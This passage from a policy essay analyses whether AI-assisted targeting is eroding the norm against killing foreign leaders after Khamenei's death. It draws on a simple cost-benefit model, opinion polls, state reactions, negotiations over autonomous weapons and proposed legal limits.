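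Accuracy doesn't make every strike worthwhile. A government that is certain to succeed avoids F but still faces R and N, so it gains only if B exceeds their sum. It doesn't gain when B is 10 or R is 25. Real governments may also overestimate B, as the attackers seem to have done in Iran.

In the starting case, the norm changes a government's decision only when the chance of success is between 60 and 80 percent. With a lower chance, the government would hold back even if there were no norm, and with a higher one it would strike despite the norm. Decades without a killing are therefore weak evidence of a strong norm if governments rarely had a good chance of success.

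Now suppose that other governments react mildly to the first strike, and N falls from 10 to 5, which lowers the threshold to 70 percent. A second government with a 75 percent chance of success, which used to hold back, now strikes because the norm has eroded, even though its software, enemy and aims are the same. The best evidence of such erosion would be killings by governments whose ability to find leaders had not improved.

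Duroy and Trenta describe how a breach can erode the norm. Each muted reaction lowers the political risk of the next killing, and each public admission without a legal argument lowers the standard of justification for everyone else. Even if software makes the first killing possible, other governments still decide how to respond, and they can interrupt this process by imposing sanctions or insisting on a legal explanation.

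The model compares a strike only with doing nothing, but a government can also negotiate, wait or bomb something else. It also treats p as known. If a government believes p is 85 percent when it is really 60 percent, it expects to gain 2.5 points but would lose 10 on average. Such an error is a serious danger with AI because nobody has enough cases to measure how often software correctly locates a president.

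### More accurate strikes

The simplest argument that AI will erode the norm is that a better chance of success will lead governments to kill more leaders, until people get used to it. A former director-general of Israel's foreign ministry, writing in The Jerusalem Post after Khamenei's death, argued that AI, autonomous drones and tracking systems had made killing leaders a more attractive way than ever to enforce rules on them. He expected it to become a legitimate policy tool, but worried that it might backfire on Israel.

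The armed drone is an encouraging precedent for this argument. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, recount that the first attempted targeted killing with a Predator drone, on 7 October 2001, was aimed at the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, who escaped. Omar then ruled most of Afghanistan, although hardly any state recognised his government. The United States therefore used its new weapon against a country's de facto leader on the first night it could. But this was less than a month after the attacks of 11 September, when killing him would have brought Washington little condemnation.

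Remote weapons also make failure less damaging, which reduces F. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, who spent six days evading capture while the news media followed the story. Few people paid attention when a Predator drone went down over Bosnia that August. But in the model, halving F from 20 to 10 lowers the threshold only from 0.8 to 0.75, because R and N account for most of the deterrence.

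Israel's past decisions suggest that greater accuracy is often not what leads a government to try to kill a foreign leader. If the former Mossad official Sima Shine is right about why Israel spared Nasser and Assad, it once held back despite decent odds of success. Her account may flatter her old employer, and Egypt and Syria could have retaliated, so the norm may not have been the only reason. Before the June 2025 war, Israeli officials already trusted their intelligence on Khamenei enough to raise the idea of a strike, but other aims came first. The change by February 2026 was at least partly in what the two governments wanted and were prepared to do.

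Reinterpretations of the American ban since the 1980s suggest that the norm had also weakened before AI could have mattered much. In the model, N might have fallen from 10 to 3 before AI arrived, lowering the threshold to 0.66. If AI then raised a government's odds from 60 to 70 percent, the government would strike. An observer could attribute the killing to the software, although it would have required both the weaker norm and the better odds.

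Leaders can respond to better targeting by protecting themselves better, which lowers p again. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer in March that Mojtaba Khamenei was largely isolated for his own safety and made decisions only "from time to time". If such measures reduce an attacker's chance of success from 85 to 70 percent, the strike in the starting case is no longer worthwhile. But they make it harder to govern, and people get careless about following them. They also make erosion of the norm harder to detect, because killings might stay rare without the norm if leaders lived in bunkers.

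### Fewer bystander deaths

Governments could find it easier to defend killing a leader if the attack harmed nobody else. Better identification and tracking might let them use a small weapon when the leader was alone. In the model, this would reduce N for that strike, and if other governments accepted the excuse often enough, N might fall for later strikes too.

Experiments support part of this argument. Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, asked Americans about hypothetical strikes and randomly varied the weapon, its effectiveness and the expected number of civilian deaths. Civilian deaths affected support most, but effectiveness also mattered. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don’t support airstrikes that kill civilians* reports that most Americans opposed strikes on suspected terrorists when the question reminded them that such strikes kill civilians. An attack that kills fewer civilians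 should therefore be more popular.

However, the norm against killing leaders was never mainly about protecting bystanders. The poison pills that the CIA sent to Cuba would probably have killed only Castro. Poison was also among the most precise weapons available to a Renaissance prince, but lawyers still condemned it. If people object to killing a leader because of the victim's office, or because it invites others to do the same, reducing the harm to bystanders does not address their objection.

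There is some evidence that people hold objections of this kind. Herzog also found that respondents relied heavily on broad categories of weapon, and that some types bothered them for reasons beyond the expected results. In *A Matter of Principle* (2026), Dill, Myers and Schubiger asked 3,360 US citizens about military interventions and found that the local population's consent mattered even when the United States would lose nothing by intervening. Another survey experiment, *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), found that Americans' judgments depended on how a country used drone strikes and who constrained their use. None of these studies tested whether people treat heads of state as a protected category, but they make it plausible that precision would not remove every objection.

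The strike on Khamenei was also less precise than this argument requires, and reportedly killed several of his relatives. An attacker who cares more about making sure the leader dies than about sparing bystanders can use AI to find the right compound and then destroy all of it.

### Attacks that a government can deny

An autonomous drone that needs no radio link might let a government kill a leader without anyone proving who sent it. If there is a 50 percent chance that others identify the attacker, and the government incurs R and N only when they do, the expected total of R and N falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Abolishing the norm would lower the threshold for this one strike by the same amount.

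The remote-controlled gun that killed the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 left no gunman to capture, but Iran still blamed Mossad, as Open Magazine's *The Decapitation Doctrine* recounts. Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement. Removing the gunman made it harder to prove who was responsible but did little to stop people from guessing.

If a president were killed, people would probably guess who did it quickly, because few governments would have both the motive and the means. Wreckage may also identify the attacker, and an intelligence service may have intercepted the planning. The victim's government does not need courtroom proof before it retaliates. It might retaliate against the wrong country, so a deniable attack also endangers people other than its target.

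Secrecy can also reduce the benefit, because an attacker who wants to frighten the next leader has to let that leader know who was responsible. If denying responsibility lowers B from 30 to 20, the threshold in the example rises back to 0.75.

A denied killing also erodes the norm less than an admitted one, because hiding it implies that killing a foreign leader is still shameful. But a long run of unsolved killings could make breaches routine and leave nobody to punish. Even so, governments have become more open about such killings since 2020. The United States and Israel did not need deniability in February 2026 because they wanted credit.

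### Spread to weaker states and armed groups

Duroy and Trenta warn that drones and long-range weapons are now so widely available that other countries could copy these killings easily. If AI also makes cheap weapons more accurate, more countries and groups will have a reasonable chance of killing at least some leaders.

But a weak state that killed the leader of a powerful one would face enormous retaliation. In the model its R might well exceed 25, so it would hold back however good its drones were. Attacking the leader of another weak state would be safer, so copying would probably start there. An armed group has less to fear because it may have no capital to bomb, and it loses almost nothing by breaking a norm between states that already treat it as criminal. If such groups kill more leaders, leaders will be in more danger, but states will not necessarily have become more tolerant of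 killing one another's leaders and may even condemn it more loudly.

The spread of these weapons could also strengthen restraint among states, because leaders who can all kill one another have a personal reason not to. Washington Monthly's *Amid War in Mideast, Lingering Questions Over Killing Iran's Leader* (2026) says this is why heads of state have rarely killed each other, even in wartime, and that it is now "open season". In The Jerusalem Post, a former Middle East editor of the Associated Press similarly called the norm against killing leaders a preservation instinct. He thought the threat to any leader travelling abroad had already grown, and wanted the attackers to present Iran as an exception.

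Suppose the norm disappears, so N falls from 10 to 0, but rivals all become more willing to strike back at a leader who orders a killing, so R rises from 10 to 20. The threshold is still 0.8, so the number of killings might not change, but leaders would now be deterred by fear of retaliation rather than by stigma.

This deterrent works only between rivals who can reach each other's leaders. Iran's threats against Trump did not stop him from approving the strike, perhaps because he thought his protection was good enough. If a powerful state attacked a weak one, N could fall while R stayed at 10, which would lower the powerful state's threshold to 0.6. Mutual vulnerability therefore protects the leaders of strong states much better than those of weak ones, as it did during the Cold War. When nuclear weapons are involved, retaliation may do far more damage than any of these numbers reflect.

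### Routine target lists

Software can make killing an ordinary administrative task. When analysts had to spend months building a file on one official, someone had to decide that he was worth the effort. If a system keeps thousands of files up to date, adding another name takes little work, and commanders may begin to ask why an official is not on the list.

Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israel had made targeted killing "into a strategy as opposed to an occasional operational necessity". Other experts worried that Israel's growing skill at assassination was making it dependent on the practice and expanding the range of people who could be targeted. Trump described the campaign against Iran's officials as a repeating process: "We killed all their leadership, and then they met to choose new leaders".

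This could erode the norm even if nobody ever decides that heads of state have lost their special status. An enemy that already treats a leader's ministers, clerics and advisers as targets may start to see the leader as one more target. Duroy and Trenta report that targeting has expanded in a similar way over the past two decades, from suspected terrorists to scientists, journalists and state officials.

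But governments were expanding their target lists long before they had AI. After the attacks of 2001, fear and a legal theory were enough for the US government to expand the CIA's list. Heads of state are also so few and well known that governments don't need an algorithm to suggest them as targets. AI therefore seems more likely to increase the number of lower-ranking officials on a list than to put the leader on it.

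Of the five arguments, this one probably best explains how AI could lower N itself, because it concerns habits as well as odds. It is also the hardest to test, because a researcher would need to know whether officials approve names more readily when software proposes them, and governments do not publish their lists or the names they rejected.

### Public support for killing leaders

Polls can measure one part of N, the political damage a government suffers at home. In the United States that damage has long been fairly small. In June 1993, just after American missiles hit Baghdad over an alleged plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush, Gallup asked 602 people about killing Saddam Hussein. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Favor Killing Saddam Hussein*, 53 percent were in favour and 37 percent were against. A later poll in Fox News' *Widespread Approval for Ousting Saddam*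 found 55 percent support for an attempt to assassinate him, the highest since pollsters first asked the question in 1997. Support had exceeded 50 percent only once before, when it reached 51 percent during the air strikes of December 1998.

These polls weaken the idea that American officials denied targeting Hussein because voters would have been appalled. The officials may have worried more about allies, the law or their own safety. If so, public opinion is a poor measure of the norm as a whole.

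Public support for assassinating foreign leaders can also fall. Carlson, in *Would Americans Fight Terrorism by Any Means Necessary?*, reports that in October 2001, 52 percent of Americans were willing to have their government assassinate leaders of countries that harboured terrorists. By January 2005, 37 percent of 480 adults were willing and 59 percent were not. Support for assassinating known terrorists also fell, from 77 to 65 percent, but stayed far above support for assassinating those leaders.

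After Khamenei's death, Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Military Action Against Iran* (2026) found that 48 percent of 1,002 registered voters considered the killings of Khamenei and more than 40 other Iranian leaders justified, while 43 percent did not. Republicans approved by 88 to 9 percent and Democrats disapproved by 71 to 18. Since 40 percent supported the war, some voters who did not support it still thought the killings were justified. But the question grouped the head of state with dozens of other officials, so the poll can't show whether voters judged his killing differently.

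AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone too far* (2026) found less support two weeks later. About a third of 1,150 adults supported air strikes to kill Iranian leaders, and many had no opinion. Some of the difference probably comes from wording, because it is easier to call a past killing justified than to support more killings. Neither poll suggests that Americans have become much more willing to kill foreign leaders since 1993, although the questions are too different to establish a trend.

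A government may gain some support for an action by taking it. YouGov (2026) reports that Republican support for overthrowing Maduro rose from 44 percent before American forces captured him to 78 percent afterwards. The attack on Iran also made Republicans more favourable to overthrowing its government, but Democrats and independents moved the other way, and overall opinion became slightly more negative. A president who needs only his own party's support may therefore suffer less political damage from a killing than polls beforehand would suggest.

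Fear of retaliation is harder to reduce, and people can think a killing was deserved but still a bad idea. *Americans Feel Less Safe after Killing of Soleimani* (RealClearPublicAffairs, 2020) describes a Chicago Council survey in which 47 percent of Americans thought the strike on Soleimani had made the country less safe and 28 percent thought it had made it safer. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 77 percent expected a terrorist attack on American soil in response to the war.

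### Experiments on drones and AI

Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments to test whether drones make Americans more willing to support military force. They described possible military operations and varied whether the United States would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Support was higher for drones than for ground troops and, for some missions, higher than for piloted aircraft. The increase was moderate, and roughly 20 to 40 percent of respondents opposed the drone operations even though no American would be at risk.

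Walsh and Schulzke also tested for moral hazard, the worry that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. When a peaceful alternative was available, respondents were no more willing to attack with drones than with other forces, and they did not think drones were more likely to succeed. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that new weapons make the public reckless, but it may not apply to presidents and generals, who know more about the weapons and have different incentives. Walsh and Schulzke also suspected that drone attacks on foreign states would meet more opposition than attacks on terrorists.

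The broadest evidence on AI comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from planning evacuation routes to destroying enemy units without human intervention. In every country, they rated AI that identified targets for air strikes as more appropriate than the fully autonomous system, which was the least popular of the six. In Britain it averaged 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7.

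People who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of its military use, and hawkish people were somewhat more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely correlated with overall support for the six uses, but it did predict opposition to the autonomous system. Using AI to find Khamenei belongs with the more acceptable uses, since people made the final decision. Voters who dislike autonomous weapons may therefore have no particular objection to software that helps a pilot kill a foreign leader.

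The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports a December 2020 survey in 28 countries, in which 62 percent opposed weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention and 21 percent supported them. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign that commissioned the survey. Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system on a battlefield, which probably sounded more acceptable.

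One experiment tested the distinction between states and terrorists more directly. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support for autonomous weapons, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If the same were true of leaders, better accuracy would make killing them more acceptable, and people would accept the killing of a state's leader as readily as a terrorist group's. The result may not apply to leaders, because killing a state's president is far more unusual than attacking its soldiers in a war.

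Surveys may also affect the norm they are meant to measure. Nylen and Carpenter suggest that answering poll questions about targeted killing can weaken people's understanding of the rules against it. *Breaking Bad?* found that asking Americans their preferences about war crimes made them worse at identifying their country's legal and ethical obligations, and that telling them about earlier results could increase support. Asking whether the government should assassinate someone implies that assassination is a normal option.

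None of these experiments varied both the target's office and the use of AI. A better one would describe a strike on either a president or a general, and say that either software or an informant had located him. Half the respondents would learn that both methods were equally reliable, and the other half that the software was more accurate. If support rose only when the software was more accurate, AI would be raising support by raising the expected chance of success (p). If support rose even at equal accuracy, the use of AI might itself make the killing seem more acceptable. Asking separately whether the strike was wise and whether it was wrong would help to distinguish greater confidence that the strike would succeed from a weaker norm against killing leaders.

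Even that experiment would study citizens, while a handful of officials make the decision. The most useful evidence would be records of why governments spared leaders they had considered killing. If a government spared a leader in 2010 because officials could not find him, then found and struck him in 2026, AI may have made the difference. If the 2010 officials could have found him but wrote that killing him was unthinkable, and the government struck him in 2026, the norm had changed.

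## How have governments responded since February 2026?

China and Russia specifically condemned the killing of Khamenei. Most Western governments criticised neither the killing nor the attackers, and some welcomed his death. Israel and the United States seem to have faced few diplomatic consequences, and by November American officials were debating whether to kill more Iranian leaders. By Duroy and Trenta's tests, the norm looks weaker in how openly the attackers admitted the killing, how they justified it and how others reacted. But there is no public record of a third country copying Israel and the United States.

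### Who condemned the killing?

Khamenei died in the first hours of a war, so a government could condemn the war without commenting on his killing. On 28 February the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that the air strikes violated international law, according to The Journal's *UN chief condemns US-Israeli attacks on Iran during emergency Security Council meeting*. He also condemned Iran's retaliation against its neighbours. He was not condemning the killing, since he told the same meeting that he could not yet confirm Khamenei's death, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported.

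The table sorts some of the other early official reactions by what they said about Khamenei.

| Reaction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Condemned the killing | China, Russia, Belarus, Malaysia, Bangladesh |
| Condemned the attack without mentioning the killing | North Korea |
| Expressed condolences or sadness without condemning the killing | Armenia, Azerbaijan, India, Turkey |
| Said few would mourn him, or that his death gave Iranians hope | Australia, Britain, Latvia, Lithuania, the European Commission |
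| Supported the strikes or celebrated his death | Argentina, Canada, Ukraine |

China came closest to stating the norm. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Killing of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the killing "a grave violation of Iran's sovereignty and security". Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Russian counterpart that the "blatant killing of a sovereign leader" was unacceptable, according to Lokmat Times' *China condemns killing of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026). Wang was objecting to an attack on an officeholder, regardless of what he had done. But the ministry's statement only urged an end to the fighting and announced no penalty.

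President Vladimir Putin wrote to Iran's president that the murder was a "cynical violation of all norms of human morality and international law", Reuters (2026) reported. But Russia gave Iran no material military support, according to SCEEUS (2026), a Swedish research centre on Eastern Europe, and Russian officials pointed out that none of the international groups both countries belong to obliges members to defend one another. Putin also may not object on principle, since Kyiv has accused Russia of many attempts to murder President Volodymyr Zelensky, as Washington Monthly recounts. Even an insincere condemnation helps the norm a little, though, because other governments can cite it against him.

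Venezuela made the most general argument, eight weeks after American forces captured its president. Its delegate told the UN's human rights body that states must respect the immunity of heads of state, or other leaders could face "unlawful bombing, abduction or assassination", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Countries at UN Slam Iran's Retaliatory Strikes*.

PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that none of the Security Council's five European members (Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Latvia) condemned the United States or Israel outright at the emergency meeting. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called Khamenei's death a defining moment that opened a path to a different Iran. John Healey, Britain's defence secretary, said that few people would mourn Khamenei. These remarks fall short of approval, because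 a person can be glad that a tyrant is dead and still object to foreign governments bombing heads of state, but neither remark included that objection.

Ukraine's government celebrated the killing on its official social media account. This was risky, since Zelensky is the foreign leader Russia has the most obvious motive to kill.

The Gulf states' more urgent complaint was that Iran had fired missiles and drones at them, even though they had assured it that nobody would attack it from their territory. On 1 March their foreign ministers called Iran's attacks "treacherous", according to Khaleej Times' *Iranian attacks on Gulf states* (2026). Ten days later the Security Council condemned the attacks in Resolution 2817, by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States* (2026). The Week (2026)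 reported that 135 member states backed the resolution. It did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, as Agence France-Presse's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) noted. Pakistan must have voted for it, although its prime minister had publicly mourned Khamenei's "martyrdom".

Russia proposed a rival text, which failed with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions, Middle East Eye reported. Russia deliberately named no party to the conflict in the draft, so it almost certainly did not condemn anyone for killing Khamenei either.

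The 135 governments that backed Resolution 2817 were objecting to missile attacks on neighbouring countries, so the vote is little evidence of what they thought of the killing. It does suggest that an attacker can escape some of the stigma by killing a leader at the start of a war, because the victim's country retaliates and within days other governments have the retaliation to condemn.

India condemned nobody. Its foreign secretary signed a condolence book a few days later without mentioning how Khamenei had died. India has close ties with Israel and the United States but also does business with Iran, so its silence probably reflects caution more than any view about killing leaders.

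### How does this compare with Soleimani?

Governments reacted cautiously to the US strike that killed Qassem Soleimani in 2020. A joint statement by Britain, France and Germany did not mention the killing but criticised the regional role of Iran and the force Soleimani had commanded. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, said that "we will not lament his death". The UN's expert on extrajudicial killings called the strike unlawful. The sharpest response came from Iraq, where the strike took place and parliament voted to expel foreign troops.

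Killing Khamenei, a head of state, was a graver breach than killing Soleimani, a general, so if the norm had kept its strength, the reaction in 2026 should have been stronger. China and Russia condemned the killing in strong terms, but European governments reacted no more strongly than they had to Soleimani's death. Healey's remark about Khamenei was much like Johnson's about Soleimani, although Kallas and others also presented Khamenei's death as a chance for political change.

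But Europe's interests had changed. In 2020 Britain, France and Germany were still trying to save the nuclear deal with Iran and hoped to prevent a war. By February 2026 the war had started, Iran had spent years supplying Russia with drones for use against Ukraine, and its security forces had killed large numbers of protesters weeks before. Finland's foreign minister mentioned the drones when she welcomed the chance of change in Iran. The mild reaction in 2026 may therefore have had more to do with Khamenei than with a new tolerance for killing heads of state. That would fit Großklaus's argument that protection weakens most for leaders whom others regard as criminals.

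A better test would be the killing of a leader whom European governments did not dislike. Nobody should want to run it.

### How did the attackers justify it?

The United States gave a legal justification for the war and a moral one for killing Khamenei. Its UN ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the Security Council that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that the United States was "taking lawful actions". Announcing Khamenei's death, President Trump called him one of the most evil people in history. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said that justice had been served. Neither Trump nor Katz gave a legal reason for killing Khamenei himself, although Schmitt and Milanovic showed that one was available.

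Just Security concludes that plausible claims of self-defence or accidental killing had disappeared. It is right about accidental killing, because the Trump administration said that it had helped to kill a man, whereas earlier administrations said that they had attacked a building. But the overall conclusion is a little too strong, since Waltz insisted that the campaign was lawful, and any such claim gives critics something to rebut.

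This openness developed over several years. When NATO bombed Libya in 2011, the Obama administration insisted it was not targeting Muammar Qaddafi. Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, later said that "the fiction was maintained" that the aim was to disable command and control. He said people had hoped every day that Qaddafi would be inside one of the buildings. In 2017 Trump wanted to kill Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, after a chemical attack. His defence secretary, James Mattis, persuaded him to bomb military targets instead. Trump at first denied he had considered killing Assad, but in 2020 he said on television that he had wanted to "take out" Assad and that Mattis had opposed it.

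Rachel VanLandingham, a former military lawyer quoted in Washington Monthly, thinks that killing Assad and bombing his forces were both unlawful options, but that the norm made the bombing seem much more legitimate. If she is right, the norm saved a foreign leader's life as recently as 2017. It depended on a cabinet member who was willing to argue with the president, which fits Kutz's view that professionals are best at protecting such norms.

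In June 2025, Trump wrote publicly that Khamenei was an easy target but that the United States would not kill him, "at least not for now". He was already discussing the killing of a head of state as an ordinary option eight months before he approved it.

Most of this American evidence concerns one president. A successor could go back to denying such attempts, which would be weak restraint but would restore some of the stigma. The same is harder to say of Israel, where the killing was carried out by a whole security establishment that had previously treated enemy heads of state as off-limits.

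### Threats since the strike

Israel reportedly also threatened to kill Khamenei's successor. This threat goes further than killing Khamenei did because it targets whoever holds the post, even before he has taken office and could be accused of ordering attacks. Iran's security chief, Ali Larijani, took the danger seriously enough to want the new leader's name kept secret.

In April, American officials feared that Israel would kill Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, during negotiations. Neither man headed the state or the government, but states have protected envoys for even longer than they have protected kings. If Araghchi had been killed at the talks in Pakistan, the 1973 convention would have applied, because it covers foreign ministers abroad. The fear suggests that American officials still cared about protecting negotiators, if only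 because they needed someone to negotiate with.

Iran has threatened Trump in turn. The South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026) reports that Israeli officials gave Trump's team intelligence about new Iranian plots against him in July, shortly before he ended a ceasefire. Although Israel may have had its own reasons for passing on the warning then, American agencies had tracked signs of such plots for years and had seen more of them since the war began. At Khamenei's funeral that week, mourners called on their government to "kill Trump".

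Those plots began as revenge for Soleimani. Senior Iranian officials authorised attempts on Trump, his secretary of state and his national security adviser, among others, and kept pursuing these targets after they had left office. Killing one general therefore put several Americans in danger for at least six years. In the model, R should include this lasting risk, which a president who thinks only about the next few weeks will probably underestimate.

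### The November debate

On 24 November NBC News reported that Trump's officials were debating whether to kill more senior Iranian leaders to remove hardliners from the government. NBC's two anonymous sources, a US official and a person familiar with the discussions, said that Trump had not made a final decision, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration debates strikes on senior Iranian leaders*. The idea had long been among his options but had resurfaced in recent weeks as he considered resuming major combat.

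Supporters argued that more killings would pressure the surviving leaders and help Trump end the war. They also wanted to show Tehran that the United States could find and kill its leaders at any time. Opponents replied that the killings would harden Iran's position and damage American credibility in future talks. Some military leaders warned that the killings could put American officials in greater danger.

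The administration did not deny the report. An official told NBC that the naval blockade of Iran would remain "in full effect" and that the president had several ways to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to *US mulls high-profile assassinations in Iran* in Hürriyet Daily News. NBC did not identify any potential targets. *Trump Officials Discuss Killing More Iranian Leaders* suggests that Mojtaba Khamenei would probably be one. That is a reasonable guess, but officials could also have been thinking of generals.

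All the reported objections were about prudence. In the model's terms, opponents argued that B was small and R was large. Nobody in these accounts said that killing a foreign leader was wrong or illegal. This is worrying for the norm because prudential objections disappear once the odds improve. If software could make a clean strike reliable and the Secret Service could guarantee the safety of American officials, only diplomatic objections would remain.

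There are two reasons not to read too much into this. People who want to change Trump's mind will choose arguments that might persuade him, so an official with moral objections could well have talked about risk. Prudence has also always been part of the case for restraint, as in Richard Helms's testimony to the Church Committee. But the committee also condemned assassination as immoral, and the accounts of the 2026 debate contain no such condemnation.

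### Has any other state copied the killing?

No other state is publicly known to have openly tried to kill a foreign head of state or government since February 2026, or to have cited Khamenei's death as a precedent for doing so. Ukraine's accusations that Russia tried to kill Zelensky date from the 2022 invasion, and Russia did not openly claim any attempt. Iran's plots against Trump also began years before the strike on Khamenei, so they are better evidence of revenge than of imitation.

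However, nine months is a short time, and few states could copy the attackers. To do so, a government must badly want a foreign leader dead, have a good chance of killing him, and face an enemy that cannot retaliate too severely. Most governments don't meet all three conditions. The lack of imitators would therefore be unsurprising even if the norm had collapsed.

Russia is probably the most likely imitator. Just Security warns that Putin might try to prove he can outdo the United States at assassination and might make killing Zelensky a priority. His note to Tehran would then be embarrassing, but he could reply that Ukraine had cheered Khamenei's death.

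So far, the two states that killed Khamenei are also the ones most openly considering further killings. The evidence to date that the norm is eroding comes mainly from those two states and from the governments that responded mildly to the killing.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

Several proposals might restore some restraint, but most would not have stopped the February strike. A proposed treaty on autonomous weapons has received the most diplomatic attention. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate such a treaty.

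States did not agree to negotiate binding rules on AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries repeatedly weakened the text over five days. A clear majority first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At about 2 a.m. on the final Saturday, states were still considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. the text contained neither. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

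A group of experts will draft that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only then whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Løvold notes that Russia and the United States can still veto binding rules at the end of the process, which makes the pessimistic view more convincing. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in the 1990s, but it would bind only the states that joined.

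Even the treaty that campaigners wanted would not have applied to the February strike, because Israeli officials chose Khamenei as the target months in advance and pilots fired the missiles. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that it is hard to assign blame under existing law when nobody has chosen the victim, but two governments boasted of having chosen Khamenei.

Some campaigners also want rules on AI in the wider targeting process. Such rules might have applied to Israel's surveillance platform, but they would probably have required a person to check its recommendations, which Israel says its officers already do. Rules on autonomous weapons would matter more for a killing in which a drone uses images of a president's face to find him in a crowd without an operator. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which would cover such a drone.

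### Limits set by AI companies

Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would not have covered the killing of Khamenei, because people made the decision and the surveillance was of Iranians.

A company could go further and forbid customers to use its models to locate a foreign head of state. It would have trouble enforcing this, since an analyst on a classified network could ask about a convoy or a bodyguard's shifts without mentioning the leader. The government could also switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. In February, Israel relied on its own classified platform, which an American company's terms of use might not have affected at all.

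### Protecting leaders at home

The parties to the 1973 convention could extend it to cover leaders while they are in their own countries. Such an amendment would have covered Khamenei.

A good objection to this is that a president who commands his country's forces from his own capital would become immune from attack while his soldiers remained targets. Few governments at war would accept that, and many people would find it unfair to the soldiers. An exception for armed conflict would address this objection, but it would revive the argument about whether Khamenei was killed during an armed conflict, since the missiles that killed him were among the first of the war.

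States would also have to enforce a new treaty, and Israel would not have arrested its own pilots. The UN Charter already prohibited the attack on Iran, but Israel and the United States went ahead. A new treaty might add to the stigma of killing a leader, but only if governments were willing to condemn a friendly state for breaking it. In March 2026, most European governments were unwilling to condemn a friendly state.

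### A US law and a congressional inquiry

An American statute could do more, since the strike depended partly on American intelligence and a president can override the existing ban. Geoffrey Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Army, asked a reporter in 2020 "what law constrains the president" if the president ordered an assassination.

Just Security calls on Congress to make assassination a crime. The Church Committee's 1975 draft law shows why the wording would matter. Its ban on conspiracies might have covered American officials who helped an ally kill a foreign leader. But it made an exception for hostilities, and American Tomahawk missiles appear to have struck Iran before Israeli missiles killed Khamenei. If so, government lawyers could have argued that the law stopped protecting him shortly before he died.

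A statute that clearly covered the February strike would have to apply to the opening attack of a war that Congress had not authorised, and to US help with another country's attack. Trump would presumably veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Prosecutions would also be difficult, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that presidents have broad immunity for official acts, and a president can pardon the officials who carried out his orders. The law might mainly give CIA officers and military lawyers a better reason to refuse such orders.

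Congress could investigate the operation without passing a new law. Just Security calls for the next Congress to do so, and to ask whether Iran posed an imminent threat and whether Khamenei was still willing to negotiate. An inquiry is at least possible, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and most Democratic voters told pollsters that the killings were unjustified.

An investigation would come too late to prevent Khamenei's killing, but it would make officials give the legal explanation they have mostly avoided. Investigators could also ask for the American records of how the United States and Israel found him, including what any software contributed, though Israel would not have to answer their questions.

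## Would the threat to leaders make crises between nuclear powers more dangerous?

The threat to leaders would probably make crises more dangerous, most of all in Korea. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership, and a North Korean law calls for immediate nuclear retaliation if an attack endangers the leader's control of the arsenal. Between the United States, Russia and China, a deliberate attempt on a leader is unlikely because the attacker could not count on escaping retaliation. The greater danger there is that one side mistakes surveillance, a cyberattack or a conventional strike for such an attempt.

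No state is publicly known to have killed the sitting leader of a nuclear power, so the evidence comes from laws, military plans, false alarms and reasoning about incentives.

### Why a nuclear state fears losing its leader

In most nuclear-armed states, one person or a very small group can order the use of nuclear weapons. This keeps the decision away from rogue officers, but it also means an enemy may be able to prevent a launch by killing the leader before the order is given. Strategists call this kind of attack nuclear decapitation.

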